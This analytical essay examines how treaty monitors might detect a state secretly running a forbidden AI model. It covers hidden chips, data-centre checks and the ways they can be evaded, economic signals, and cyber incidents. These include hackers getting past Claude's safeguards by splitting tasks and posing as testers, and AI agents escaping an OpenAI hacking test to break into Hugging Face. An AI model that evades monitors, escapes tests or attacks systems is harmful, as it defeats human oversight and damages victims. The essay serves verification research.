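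The cheater would also need somewhere to house so many chips. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has the most computing power of any site in Epoch AI's database, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts of computing equipment. At the same efficiency, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would need about 1.3 gigawatts, more than any site Epoch AI lists, and 500,000 would need about 425 megawatts. Newer chips would reduce these figures. In the scenario's worst case, China builds its covert project under a hydroelectric dam, where electricity and cooling water would be close by.

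A state that only wants to run a model needs far fewer chips. Even the bottom of the interval, 200,000 H100-equivalents, is 20 times what the fleet of 200,000 agents needs. If enforcement left the state with only a tenth of that, it could still run the fleet twice over. AI research at the pace of a leading company would be much harder, since by Dean's forecast it takes more than a million H100-equivalents. Better chip records could therefore do a lot to prevent a covert project from quickly building a stronger successor, but much less to prevent it from using its existing model for espionage or military planning.

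## Could monitors spot the model among permitted uses of declared data centres?

Instead of using a hidden site, a state could run a covert model in a declared data centre, alongside AI work that the agreement allows. Monitors would then know where the chips are, but would have to work out what is running on them. Harack and colleagues conclude that remote monitoring can show in broad terms how a state is investing in computing, but is of limited use for checking rules about the computations themselves. To check those rules, monitors need the state's cooperation.

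### Why lawful use provides cover

The volume of lawful inference is huge. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft on how rival states could check each other's data centres, uses the example of a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers about 17 billion requests a day. By the formula used earlier, a thousand covert agents would need 50 H100-equivalents, or roughly one in 4,000 of that fleet's chips.

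Much of the content is also confidential. Customers send medical records and trade secrets to AI models, and governments may send classified intelligence. Baker and colleagues note that some leading AI companies let customers choose "zero data retention", under which the company doesn't store their requests.

From outside the data centre, a covert model's traffic looks much like a permitted model's. Both receive and return text, usually encrypted, and run on the same chips. Someone monitoring the cables could estimate how busy the data centre was, but could not tell which weights had produced the answers.

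### What each check could prove

Researchers have proposed seven main checks, but no state yet uses them on a rival's AI data centres.

| Check | What a clean result would show | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power and network patterns | The chips ran inference and did no training | Laboratory tests on a single chip; simulations of whole sites |
| Compute accounting | Declared work explains nearly all the chip time | Proposal, though suitable meters may exist |
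| Recomputing sampled outputs | The declared model produced the sampled outputs | Demonstrated on small models |
| Approved-model list | The agreement permits the declared model | Proposal |
| Network taps | The record of data entering and leaving the chips is complete | Ordinary taps are on sale; versions for rival states are at an early stage |
| On-chip records | A particular chip ran a particular model on a particular input | Current chips have some of the features, but probably can't withstand attack by a state |
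| Whistleblowers | Nobody who is willing to talk knows of a violation | Common in other industries |

### Power and network patterns

Training and inference affect a chip's power use differently. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of one Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 open language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. From five-second recordings, they could distinguish training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models they had not used to develop the classifier. The step that updates the weights made training particularly recognisable. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. For three of them, a detector hardened against such disguises, but not against the one being tested, still caught training at least 99 per cent of the time.

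These tests used a probe on a single chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers the harder case of a whole data centre with one outside meter, but it relies on simulated power traces and discusses other loads that can imitate training. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected classification by power use to be difficult if a state was trying to defeat it. They were more hopeful about restricting network connections. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but have only a slow link to the outside, fast enough for text but too slow for a large distributed training run.

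Distinguishing training from inference helps monitors catch covert training, but does little to reveal a covert model that a state has already trained. Running that model is inference, and so is most of the lawful work around it. Even a perfect classifier would label both as inference and give monitors no reason for suspicion. Baker and colleagues consider the distinction between training and inference too coarse for rules that ban only certain kinds of deployment.

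AI research is a partial exception. Many of its experiments involve training, so if a state had its covert model do this research in a declared data centre, monitors might notice the experiments even if they couldn't tell which model had designed them.

### Compute accounting

For compute accounting, Baker and colleagues describe three ways to check whether the declared work explains all the chip time. Monitors could compare the hours that chips were active with the hours the declared work should have taken. They could estimate the number of operations from power use. Or they could compare each chip's physical signature, such as its pattern of power use over time, with the one expected from the declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines this third approach.

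The main difficulty is that the same amount of chip time can produce very different amounts of work. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip's utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent. At 20 per cent utilisation, the fleet of 10,000 H100-equivalents generates 10 million tokens per second. If monitors can confirm only 9 million, the whole fleet may have run at 18 per cent, which would be unremarkable, or 1,000 of the chips may have been running something else, enough, by the formula, for 20,000 covert agents.

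Compute accounting would therefore probably expose a state that used a large part of a data centre to run a covert model for economic production. It would be much less likely to expose a model used for espionage or military planning on a few hundred chips. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small deployments could fall within the margins of error of power meters and similar sensors.

### Recomputing outputs

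A more direct check is to rerun some of the declared work. The operator records which model produced each output. Monitors choose outputs at random, give the same inputs to the recorded model on a computer they trust, and compare the results. If a covert model wrote an answer that the operator attributed to an approved model, the approved model would normally write something different.

This works best if a model gives exactly the same answer each time. Chips round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits of the result and occasionally a word in the answer. Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to exact repetition and think fairly simple methods could remove each one. Cankaya exactly reproduced the output of a small open model, using a record of details such as the hardware, the software and the number of requests the chip processed together.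 A commenter on the draft objected that requiring this of every data centre would mean re-engineering all the software, but later conceded that the burden was lighter for inference than for training.

Recomputation can confirm which model ran, and monitors can then easily check whether that model is on an approved list by comparing its weights with the registered ones. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues leaves inference on existing models lawful, so the list could begin with those models. Cankaya gives the example of a stricter rule that would require states to get approval for every AI system before using it, even internally.

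Deciding which models belong on the list is harder. A small model may be distilled from a covert one, so monitors would need to know a model's origin as well as its size. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring a declared training history, which monitors could also check, for models in large-scale use.

Scher and Thiergart propose keeping a model's weights inside a closely watched data centre, so that monitors know about every copy in use. This would help control approved models, but not a covert model that the state never registered.

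### How many outputs to check

Suppose that 0.1 per cent of outputs come from an unapproved model, and that a check always recognises them. A random sample misses the unapproved model with a probability of 0.999. The probability that *n* samples catch it at least once is therefore:

1 − 0.999^*n*

With 3,000 samples, the probability is 95 per cent. It is only 26 per cent with 300 samples, but 99.995 per cent with 10,000.

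The chance of catching the model depends on the share of outputs that are unapproved, and barely on the size of the data centre. In Cankaya's example fleet, an unapproved share of 0.1 per cent would be 17 million requests a day. Monitors who checked 3,000 requests a day, or about one in 5.7 million, would have a 95 per cent chance of catching the model each day.

Because so few checks are needed, each one can use a lot of computing. Cankaya considers zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let an operator prove, without revealing a model's weights, that the model produced a particular output. In published tests, one such proof for a 13-billion-parameter model took about 803 seconds on a single GPU. At that speed, 28 GPUs could produce 3,000 proofs a day. Cankaya estimates that a model a hundred times larger would need about ten times as much computing per proof.

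Small-scale use is much harder to catch. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one unapproved output, monitors must check about three divided by the share of outputs that are unapproved. If 50 officials each sent a covert model 200 requests a day through the same fleet, those 10,000 requests would produce about one in 1.7 million of the fleet's outputs. Monitors would then need about 5.1 million checks, which would take more than four and a half years at 3,000 a day or about seven weeks at 100,000 a day.

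The checks also have to be reliable. If each check recognised an unapproved output only half the time, testing 3,000 samples would have a 78 per cent chance of catching a model that produced 0.1 per cent of outputs.

### Keeping a complete record

Monitors can't sample outputs that nobody recorded, and one reason for not recording them is customers' privacy. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running the model, so privacy is a bigger obstacle than expense. They suggest deleting records after a few days or letting large customers keep their own.

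They also suggest exempting customers with small amounts of data. The exemption is reasonable if a violation needs thousands of chips, because many small customers would then have to collude. It is riskier if a few dozen officials can gain an advantage from the model, because their office could count as a small customer.

Network taps, which copy the data passing along a cable, could prevent deliberate gaps. In Cankaya's design, taps on the cables in and out of each group of a few hundred chips turn the data into hashes, short codes that can be used to check whether data matches the original. The monitors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. When monitors pick a hash, the operator fails the check unless it supplies the matching data to computers in a sealed room at the data centre. Those computers rerun the work and release little more than whether it passed.

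If the taps cover every connection, a covert model can't send out an answer without leaving a hash that the operator may later have to explain. Guards and inspectors would have to make sure there were no other connections. Stock exchanges and telecommunications companies already use taps, but a treaty would need versions that work when neither side trusts the other's equipment. The hardware firm Amodo Design divided the engineering needed for taps and recomputation into 17 parts and classed only four as active, according to the description of *Fides*, an open-source test version of such a tap.

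Chips could also keep the record themselves. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, could make it sign a certificate identifying the model, input and output for each piece of work. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually give the most precise results, and a limited version already exists. But they doubt that current chips are secure enough. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this general kind. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive, since 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

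Baker and colleagues think only two of their six layers, taps and on-chip records, might work against small deployments, so these two are especially important here.

### Whistleblowers

Staff may know things that no technical record would show, including what the model is for. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between monitors and the relevant employees, in a building that the monitors secure. Since all of these employees would attend, a meeting wouldn't single anyone out. The monitors could ask each employee whether the operator's declarations match what they know.

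Whistleblower programmes have long been used in other fields. The SEC, the American financial regulator, awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. Such programmes are promising for AI development because hundreds of people work on a leading model. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. But a state needs far fewer people to run a finished model on a small scale, and it can choose them for their loyalty. Baker and colleagues think methods that rely on staff are unlikely to be dependable in that case.

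### False alarms

So far the examples have assumed that an honest operator never fails a check. Suppose instead that each check has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, perhaps because of a hardware fault or a wrong entry in the record. With 3,000 checks a day, even an honest operator would cause an average of three alarms a day, and at least one on 95 per cent of days, so monitors would learn very little from a single alarm.

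Monitors could repeat each failed check. If the errors were independent, this would cut the false-alarm rate to one in a million, or about one a year. But a wrong entry in the record would cause the same failure again, so someone would have to investigate.

Cankaya treats this as a serious problem for deterrence. If monitors readily accept malfunction as an explanation, a cheater has less to fear, but if they treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya's draft recommends that both sides test the system for typical errors and agree beforehand on how to investigate them, but it does not specify the procedure. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, followed if necessary by a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown. A commenter on the draft argued that no such procedure can fully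 compensate for a detector that raises too many false alarms.

Spotting the model is probably manageable if monitors only want to know which model produced an answer, since they can rerun the model and compare the text. It would be harder if they also had to judge what the answer was for. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors to look for forbidden uses of approved models, but another commenter expected the inspectors to flag a lot of innocent work. Monitors looking for an unapproved model don't need to judge what its answers are for.

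### Exempt government computing

All of these checks require access, and armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably ask for exemptions. Three of the five routes to advantage (cyber operations, military planning and intelligence) are largely their work. If a state runs its covert model only at an exempt site, monitors will never find it by sampling elsewhere. Sampling is also much less effective if the state runs most of its covert work at an exempt site. Suppose that unapproved outputs are again 0.1 per cent of the total, but nine-tenths of them come from a small exempt site. The rest make up only about 0.01 per cent of the outputs open to sampling, so 3,000 samples have a 26 per cent chance of including one.

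Harack and colleagues plan for this problem. They assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even the most sensitive work. One of their proposals combines special monitoring hardware with a data centre that both sides have verified, where computers could check secret material without revealing it. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons and other mobile military devices, where they expect only limited verification even after five years of effort.

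Experience with nuclear weapons suggests that a system for checking secret material would be hard to build. Researchers have developed devices that measure a warhead and show inspectors only whether it passes. But according to Cankaya, three decades of work on electronics that both sides can trust have produced only extremely simple chips. A computer that reruns a large language model is far more complex. To avoid this problem, Cankaya proposes giving each side its own computer and releasing a result only if the computers agree. A military would still have to let a rival's equipment process its secrets.

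A less intrusive option is to limit the number of chips at exempt sites. Baker and colleagues point out that monitors can check such a limit without knowing what the chips are doing. But even a strict limit might leave enough chips for espionage or military planning, which need far fewer than AI research does.

Baker and colleagues also observe that a state trying to avoid detection will choose the part of the system where monitors are least likely to catch it. Better checks on commercial data centres would therefore make it harder to use a covert model across an economy, but a state that wanted one for espionage or military planning could run it at exempt or undeclared sites.

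## Would economic or scientific results give the model away?

A state that hides its chips, or runs the model at an exempt site, still wants to benefit from the model. The results are most likely to become public if the state uses it for economic production, though it might also use it for civilian science and publish the findings. AI research kept inside one organisation leaves outsiders much less to see. Other states could collect much of this evidence without visiting any site, but a result counts as an anomaly only if it exceeds normal variation.

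### Growth and productivity

An obvious figure to watch is total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Economists calculate it as a remainder:

productivity growth = output growth − (labour's share × labour growth) − (capital's share × capital growth)

Suppose an economy grows by 3 per cent in a year, while its labour grows by 1 per cent and its capital by 2 per cent. If labour's share of income is 0.6 and capital's is 0.4, productivity growth is 3 − 0.6 − 0.8, or 1.6 per cent. Employment figures don't include covert AI agents, so most of what the agents produce would show up as productivity growth.

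But the effect would be small. By the earlier estimates, adding 1 per cent to a workforce the size of America's would take about 85,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents. With labour's share of income at 0.6, that would raise output by about 0.6 per cent. If this happened within one year, it would add about 0.6 percentage points to that year's growth.

Official statistics are rarely that precise. According to BEA (2015), the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its first estimate of American growth 30 days after each quarter and further estimates after 60 and 90 days, then revises the figures for years. BEA (2023) puts the average revision to a quarter's growth rate at 0.5 percentage points after one month and 1.2 points between the first estimate and the latest. The agency's most recent review, BEA (2026), describes the updates as generally small. Its figures correctly show whether the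 economy is growing or shrinking 95 per cent of the time, and they are accurate enough for most purposes, but analysts looking for a covert model would need to detect a change of about half a point. Errors in single quarters partly cancel out over a year, but the analysts would also have to know how fast the economy would have grown without the model.

Productivity figures for the autumn of 2026 show how large an ordinary surprise can be. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 per cent, a figure the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published about five weeks after the quarter ended. Forecasters had expected 2.8 per cent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). The increase over the whole year was only 2.1 per cent, according to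 the title of BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Total factor productivity figures take longer to appear. BLS published those for major industries in 2025 in *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* on 20 November 2026, almost eleven months after the year ended.

Gains in a single industry are easier to see. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in the sector rose by 13.7 per cent in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.17 per cent in the whole economy. The sector includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres. Its output per worker usually grows faster than the rest of the economy's, but the average since 2010 was only 7.68 per cent. These companies are known to use AI, yet the St. Louis Fed says only that AI may be the cause. Attributing such a rise to a particular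 covert model would be much harder. A state could also spread the model's work over many industries so that none of them stood out.

These are all American figures, published on a fixed schedule. A government that cheats on a treaty could delay or falsify its own figures. Analysts might then learn more from the customs records of its trading partners.

### Patents, trading profits, chips and drugs

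Patents are a slow guide to invention. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the inventor files it, and an inventor who prefers secrecy doesn't have to file. Applications also rise when governments pay firms to file them, as Chinese local governments did for years.

Trading profits would come much faster if the model could predict prices. Large American investment managers have to report their shareholdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter, but these reports leave out short positions, and a state could divide its trades among many accounts. Luck can also produce an impressive record. Among 1,000 funds with an even chance of beating the market each year, about one would beat it ten years in a row. Even returns far beyond what luck explains have a precedent that involves no covert model. The Medallion fund of the American firm Renaissance Technologies reportedly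 averaged more than 60 per cent a year before fees over three decades, starting in the 1980s.

A chip is better evidence, because a rival can buy one and take it apart. In September 2023 the firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and found a more advanced Chinese-made processor than many people in Washington had expected. Outsiders had noticed the jump within days of the phone's release, but the manufacturer had achieved it by getting more out of older equipment. A chip well designed for its manufacturing process would be a more specific sign of AI help, though good engineers could also have designed it.

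Evidence from drugs would take the longest to appear. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) discuss the objection that AI may speed up drug discovery but do little to speed up clinical trials, which take years. They accept that trials are a bottleneck but want researchers to look for ways to ease it, for example by testing drugs in computer simulations. Until the bottleneck eases, an unusual number of drug candidates entering trials would be an earlier sign of a covert model than an unusual number of approved medicines.

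| Sign | Ordinary variation | Usual delay | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth or productivity out of line with inputs | A quarter's growth figure changes by 1.2 points on average between first and latest estimates | One to three months; nearly a year for detailed productivity figures | Permitted AI, an investment boom, errors in the data |
| A burst of patents | Large swings when subsidies or rules change | About 18 months | Subsidies, a change in company strategy |
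| A burst of discoveries | A handful of famous mathematics problems a year, until 2026 | None after publication, but the state may never publish | Permitted AI, late updates to databases |
| Unusual trading profits | Some funds win for years by luck | Weeks for some shareholdings; other trades may stay private | Skill, luck, inside information |
| A sudden gain in chip design | Uneven progress from one generation to the next | Months or years to manufacture; days or weeks to examine | Better manufacturing, more engineers, stolen designs |
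| A sudden gain in drug design | Most candidates fail | Years, because of trials | Permitted AI, a new biological discovery |

### How visible was the jump in mathematics in 2026?

Mathematics offers a recent test of how visible a jump in AI ability can be. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months. The previous record for a whole year was four. At that record pace, mathematicians would have resolved about two problems in six months. If solutions arrived independently and at random at that rate, the chance of 32 or more would be less than one in 10^26.

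Specialists needed no such calculation. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, and within days Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) had collected mathematicians' responses. One result concerned the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced. Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians, had considered it "complete science fiction".

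Yet outsiders knew about the jump only because the companies behind it had announced it. The model behind the 722 papers was unreleased. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that the version of Astra that had earlier solved those ten problems was also unreleased. djbinder recounts that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models. If the companies had kept these results private, mathematicians would have had no published anomaly to explain.

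The computing would have been just as easy to miss. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took roughly 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems. If each failure took as many tokens, the whole effort used between 4 and 80 billion. By the earlier formula, 1,000 H100-equivalents running a model with 100 billion active parameters could generate that many in an hour to a day. OpenAI's model may be larger, and Leech and colleagues infer that the zeta function result took far more computing than the others. Still, a state could probably produce a historic burst of discoveries on a small part of the cluster that trained its model, so if it didn't publish them, monitors couldn't count on heavy computing use to reveal the work.

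A covert user could also publish selectively. Two famous solutions a year, each under a professor's name, would not have exceeded the old record. The user might also skip mathematics altogether, because much of the benefit of a proof is the credit for publishing it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical implications of the October results, although he expects practical uses to follow once people understand the ideas behind them. A state that wanted an advantage sooner would give the model more useful problems, such as undersea sensing, and keep the answers secret. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress at the old pace, and missile submarines might no longer be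 able to hide.

Less dramatic jumps are hard to recognise even in public records. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) found that 111 of them had changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but researchers had solved some of these years before and only later rediscovered or checked the solutions. Willems, who tracks the list, found 224 more resolved problems than in the first snapshot, but the number still unresolved had risen from 640 to 645 because the list keeps growing. Willems cautions that comparing the dates of these changes with the release dates of AI models doesn't show which model helped, if any did.

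The record may become less informative as mathematicians respond to AI. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Researchers may therefore stop sharing promising ideas. If honest researchers work in secret and publish complete results without warning, a covert programme that does the same will look normal.

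### Why openly used AI hardly shows in profits

Most companies that use AI can't point to much effect on their profits, even though they have every reason to boast about it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a McKinsey survey, found that nearly nine in ten respondents' organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. Only 37 per cent of respondents attributed any operating profit to it, about the same as a year earlier, and about 6 per cent reported a significant effect that amounted to at least 5 per cent of operating profit. By contrast, 80 per cent said AI had made them personally more productive. These are respondents' own estimates and may be too high or too low. But if managers who know which AI tools they bought see so little effect in their accounts, foreign analysts are unlikely to see more.

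Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to improve quickly, but they explain this gap by arguing that human and organisational change will determine how quickly it affects society. Pruet and colleagues report a similar view from Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who thinks AI's effect on the armed forces depends mostly on how well they absorb it. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the more than five million American GPUs devoted to AI in early 2026 could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. They thought output on that scale had not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because the models weren't good enough or because nobody had found the right way to use them. They compared this with factories that first used electricity only to replace their central source of mechanical power.

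If these authors are right, a covert model in economic use might take years to show up in the statistics. Missing that signal is less worrying because the state would also wait years for most of the economic benefit. The exceptions are uses that require few people to change how they work, such as trading or chip design, where a small team could benefit long before the wider economy did. A government could also order a few companies to reorganise around the model. The most successful companies McKinsey studied redesigned their work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines, so a company that secretly had a better model might look like one of them.

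### How much does an alarm prove?

Even a good statistical sign proves little if covert programmes are rare. Suppose analysts think there is a 2 per cent chance that a given state has one. Their test, such as looking for an unexplained jump in productivity, flags half of the states that have a programme and 10 per cent of those that don't. A flagged state would then have only about a 9 per cent chance of having a programme. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has enough known cases to measure them.

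Out of 1,000 such cases, 20 would be real programmes and 980 would be innocent. The test would give an alarm for 10 of the real programmes and 98 of the innocent cases. The probability that an alarm indicates a real programme is therefore:

10 ÷ (10 + 98) ≈ 9%

An alarm raises the probability from 2 to 9 per cent, which is a good reason to look more closely but weak grounds for sanctions. The lack of an alarm is even less informative, lowering the probability only to 1.1 per cent.

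A second sign helps a great deal if it is independent of the first, meaning that showing one sign doesn't make the other more likely, either among real programmes or among innocent cases. Suppose the second test has the same error rates as the first. It would flag 5 of the 10 remaining real programmes and about 10 of the 98 innocent cases, so the probability that a case showing both signs is a real programme rises to 34 per cent.

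| Independent signs present | Probability of a covert programme | Real programmes that would show all of them |
|---|---|---|
| None checked | 2% | – |
| One | 9% | 50% |
| Two | 34% | 25% |
| Three | 72% | 12.5% |

The last column shows that governments miss more programmes when they wait for greater certainty. If they act only when they have three signs, they will miss seven out of eight programmes.

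Economic and scientific signs are unlikely to be independent, because a good permitted model could raise productivity, patents and discoveries at the same time. If half of the innocent cases that set off the first test also set off the second, both tests would flag 5 real programmes and 49 innocent cases. The probability that a flagged case was a real programme would still be 9 per cent, so the second sign would have added nothing.

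Analysts would gain more from a different kind of evidence, such as a missing batch of chips or a warehouse with far more cooling equipment than it needs. If such a sign appeared in half of the real programmes but only 1 per cent of the innocent cases, independently of the productivity jump, the probability of a real programme would rise from 9 to 84 per cent. Economic anomalies may therefore be most useful for deciding where to point satellites or which chip records to check. This fits the supporting role that Baker and colleagues give to public information.

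The starting probability also matters. If intelligence reports had already raised the probability of covert use to 20 per cent, the same productivity alarm would raise it to 56 per cent. Without such a lead, analysts who checked 20 honest states every quarter, with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, would have eight innocent cases a year to investigate.

### Lawful progress and a frozen frontier

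How often innocent cases set off an alarm depends largely on what permitted AI can do. In 2026 a surprising proof, product or jump in output might have come from a model released the month before, or from one that a company hadn't yet announced. Analysts would have to revise their baseline after almost every release. If this tripled the share of innocent cases that set off an alarm, to 30 per cent, the probability of a covert programme after an alarm would fall from 9 to about 3 per cent.

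An agreement that stopped permitted models from becoming more capable would make surprising results easier to interpret. If it cut the false-alarm rate to 2 per cent, a single alarm would mean a 34 per cent chance of a covert programme, the same chance that two independent alarms gave before. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues comes close to such a freeze because it bans large training runs.

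Under a freeze, governments could also measure what the permitted models can do and use that as a baseline. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* shows how this might work in mathematics. They selected 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 each per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3 per cent). If one country's mathematicians then solved thirty of the rest in a few months, those five systems on that budget would be unlikely to explain the result. Before suspecting a covert model, analysts would have to rule out heavier spending on permitted models, since AISI found that extra tokens can produce large gains on difficult mathematics. They could test this by giving the permitted models a larger budget.

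The economic baseline would take much longer to settle. Companies would still be learning to use the permitted models years after the freeze, and cheaper inference would let them run more copies. A late surge in productivity could therefore come entirely from permitted models. Factories similarly gained more from electricity once they had reorganised around it.

Signs of a covert model would be clearer under a freeze than under an agreement like Plan A, where everyone's AI keeps improving, but the model may also be worth more to its owner.

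## Would military or cyber use give the model away?

The victim of an attack has more reason to investigate than an economist who sees growth rise by half a percentage point. But to catch a covert model, investigators would have to establish that there was an attack and not a malfunction, that AI did much of the work, and that the AI was a model the agreement forbids. Three cyber cases from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how far they might get. No agreement was in force, so nobody was looking for a forbidden model. The closest equivalent to that last step is whether anyone could tell which model the attackers had used.

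### The espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's model, Claude, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and investigated it for ten days, during which it banned accounts and notified affected organisations. The group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

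Anthropic could answer all three questions from its own records. It knew which model was involved because the requests came to its own service. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, partly because requests arrived at a rate no person could sustain, often several per second. Anthropic does not mention any victim raising the alarm first.

Even with this view, the company did not notice immediately. The hackers divided the work into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and they claimed to be security professionals testing their clients' defences. The company eventually detected them through their sustained activity.

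A state that ran its own model would have no outside provider watching its requests. Its victims would see only the activity that reached their networks. In this campaign, that activity came mostly from freely available hacking tools, so the victims might well have noticed a break-in without seeing any sign of Claude.

AI providers currently see a lot of hackers using their models. Malpedia, a German catalogue of malware research, lists 37 numbered threat actors under the misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. If a state's hackers suddenly stopped using foreign AI services, that might be a faint sign that the state had a better model of its own. But the hackers might equally have switched to an open model, which they could run without a provider seeing what they did.

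### An exploit with an invented score

In May 2026, Google announced that it had found criminals with a zero-day exploit (a way to use a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that it believed AI had helped to develop. It was the first such case Google had identified. The criminals planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this. The software's maker has since fixed the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

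Google had high confidence that AI was involved because the attackers' code contained signs such as a made-up severity score and textbook-like formatting. But Google could not say which model had written the code. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) reports only that the company did not believe it was Google's own model, Gemini.

A careful programmer could remove such signs in minutes. They are also typical of language models, so they would not distinguish a covert model from a permitted one. A more capable model might not invent a score.

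Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on investigations at victims' sites, records from Gemini and the group's own research. If a state used a covert model, Google would lose only the Gemini records. It could still discover attacks but would have trouble identifying the model, as it did in the cases it reported.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A break-in in July 2026 is the closest thing to a real test, because no outsider had seen the main model involved. The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Its alarm system, which uses AI to sort security warnings, detected the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), Hugging Face said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

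Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the agents. It wrongly suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards the attacker had bypassed or an open model with no restrictions. The agents belonged to OpenAI and had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities. Most ran an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, was also used, without its usual safeguards.

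According to OpenAI, its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert revealed suspicious activity inside OpenAI, with no apparent connection to the break-in. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies compared evidence. OpenAI made its role public the next day.

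The victim therefore recognised an AI attack within days, but only the model's owner, OpenAI, identified the model, about a week after the break-in ended. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

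A cheating state would not have contacted the victim to exchange findings. But Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might have traced the attack to OpenAI without help. That would have identified the operator but not the model. A government in OpenAI's position could have blamed rogue employees using a permitted model, and the victim would have had little evidence against that claim. Professional hackers would also have tried harder to hide where they were working from.

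| Case | Who noticed the act | What pointed to AI | Who identified the model | What would change with a covert model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage through Claude | Anthropic | Its records of requests | Anthropic | No outside company would see the requests |
| Zero-day exploit | Google, before wide use | Signs left in the code | Nobody | The state could clean the code |
| Hugging Face | The victim | Thousands of automated actions | OpenAI, with the victim's help | The owner would keep quiet |

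Detection also depends on the victim's own tools. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then used an open model, GLM-5.2, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Under an agreement that froze permitted models, victims might have to analyse a covert model's work with much weaker ones.

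### From AI to a forbidden model

The speed and number of actions revealed the use of AI in two of these cases, but a state could slow its agents down. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 experts, consider an inhuman pace a low-value sign because it is easy to disguise. They have more confidence in excessive thoroughness and in a mismatch between skill and purpose, such as state-level hacking for a trivial purpose. Looking for a mismatch would not help detect an intelligence service's use of AI, because such a service already has state-level skills and goals.

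To infer that an attacker used a forbidden model, analysts would also have to rule out people and permitted AI. As with the Erdős problems, they could give permitted models the same task and see whether any found the flaw the attacker used. If none did, a talented human team might still have found it.

Lee cites a Google count of 90 zero-day flaws that attackers used in 2025, about 12 (15 per cent) more than the year before. If a covert model added five a year, the increase would be indistinguishable from normal variation, and the count includes only flaws that somebody discovered.

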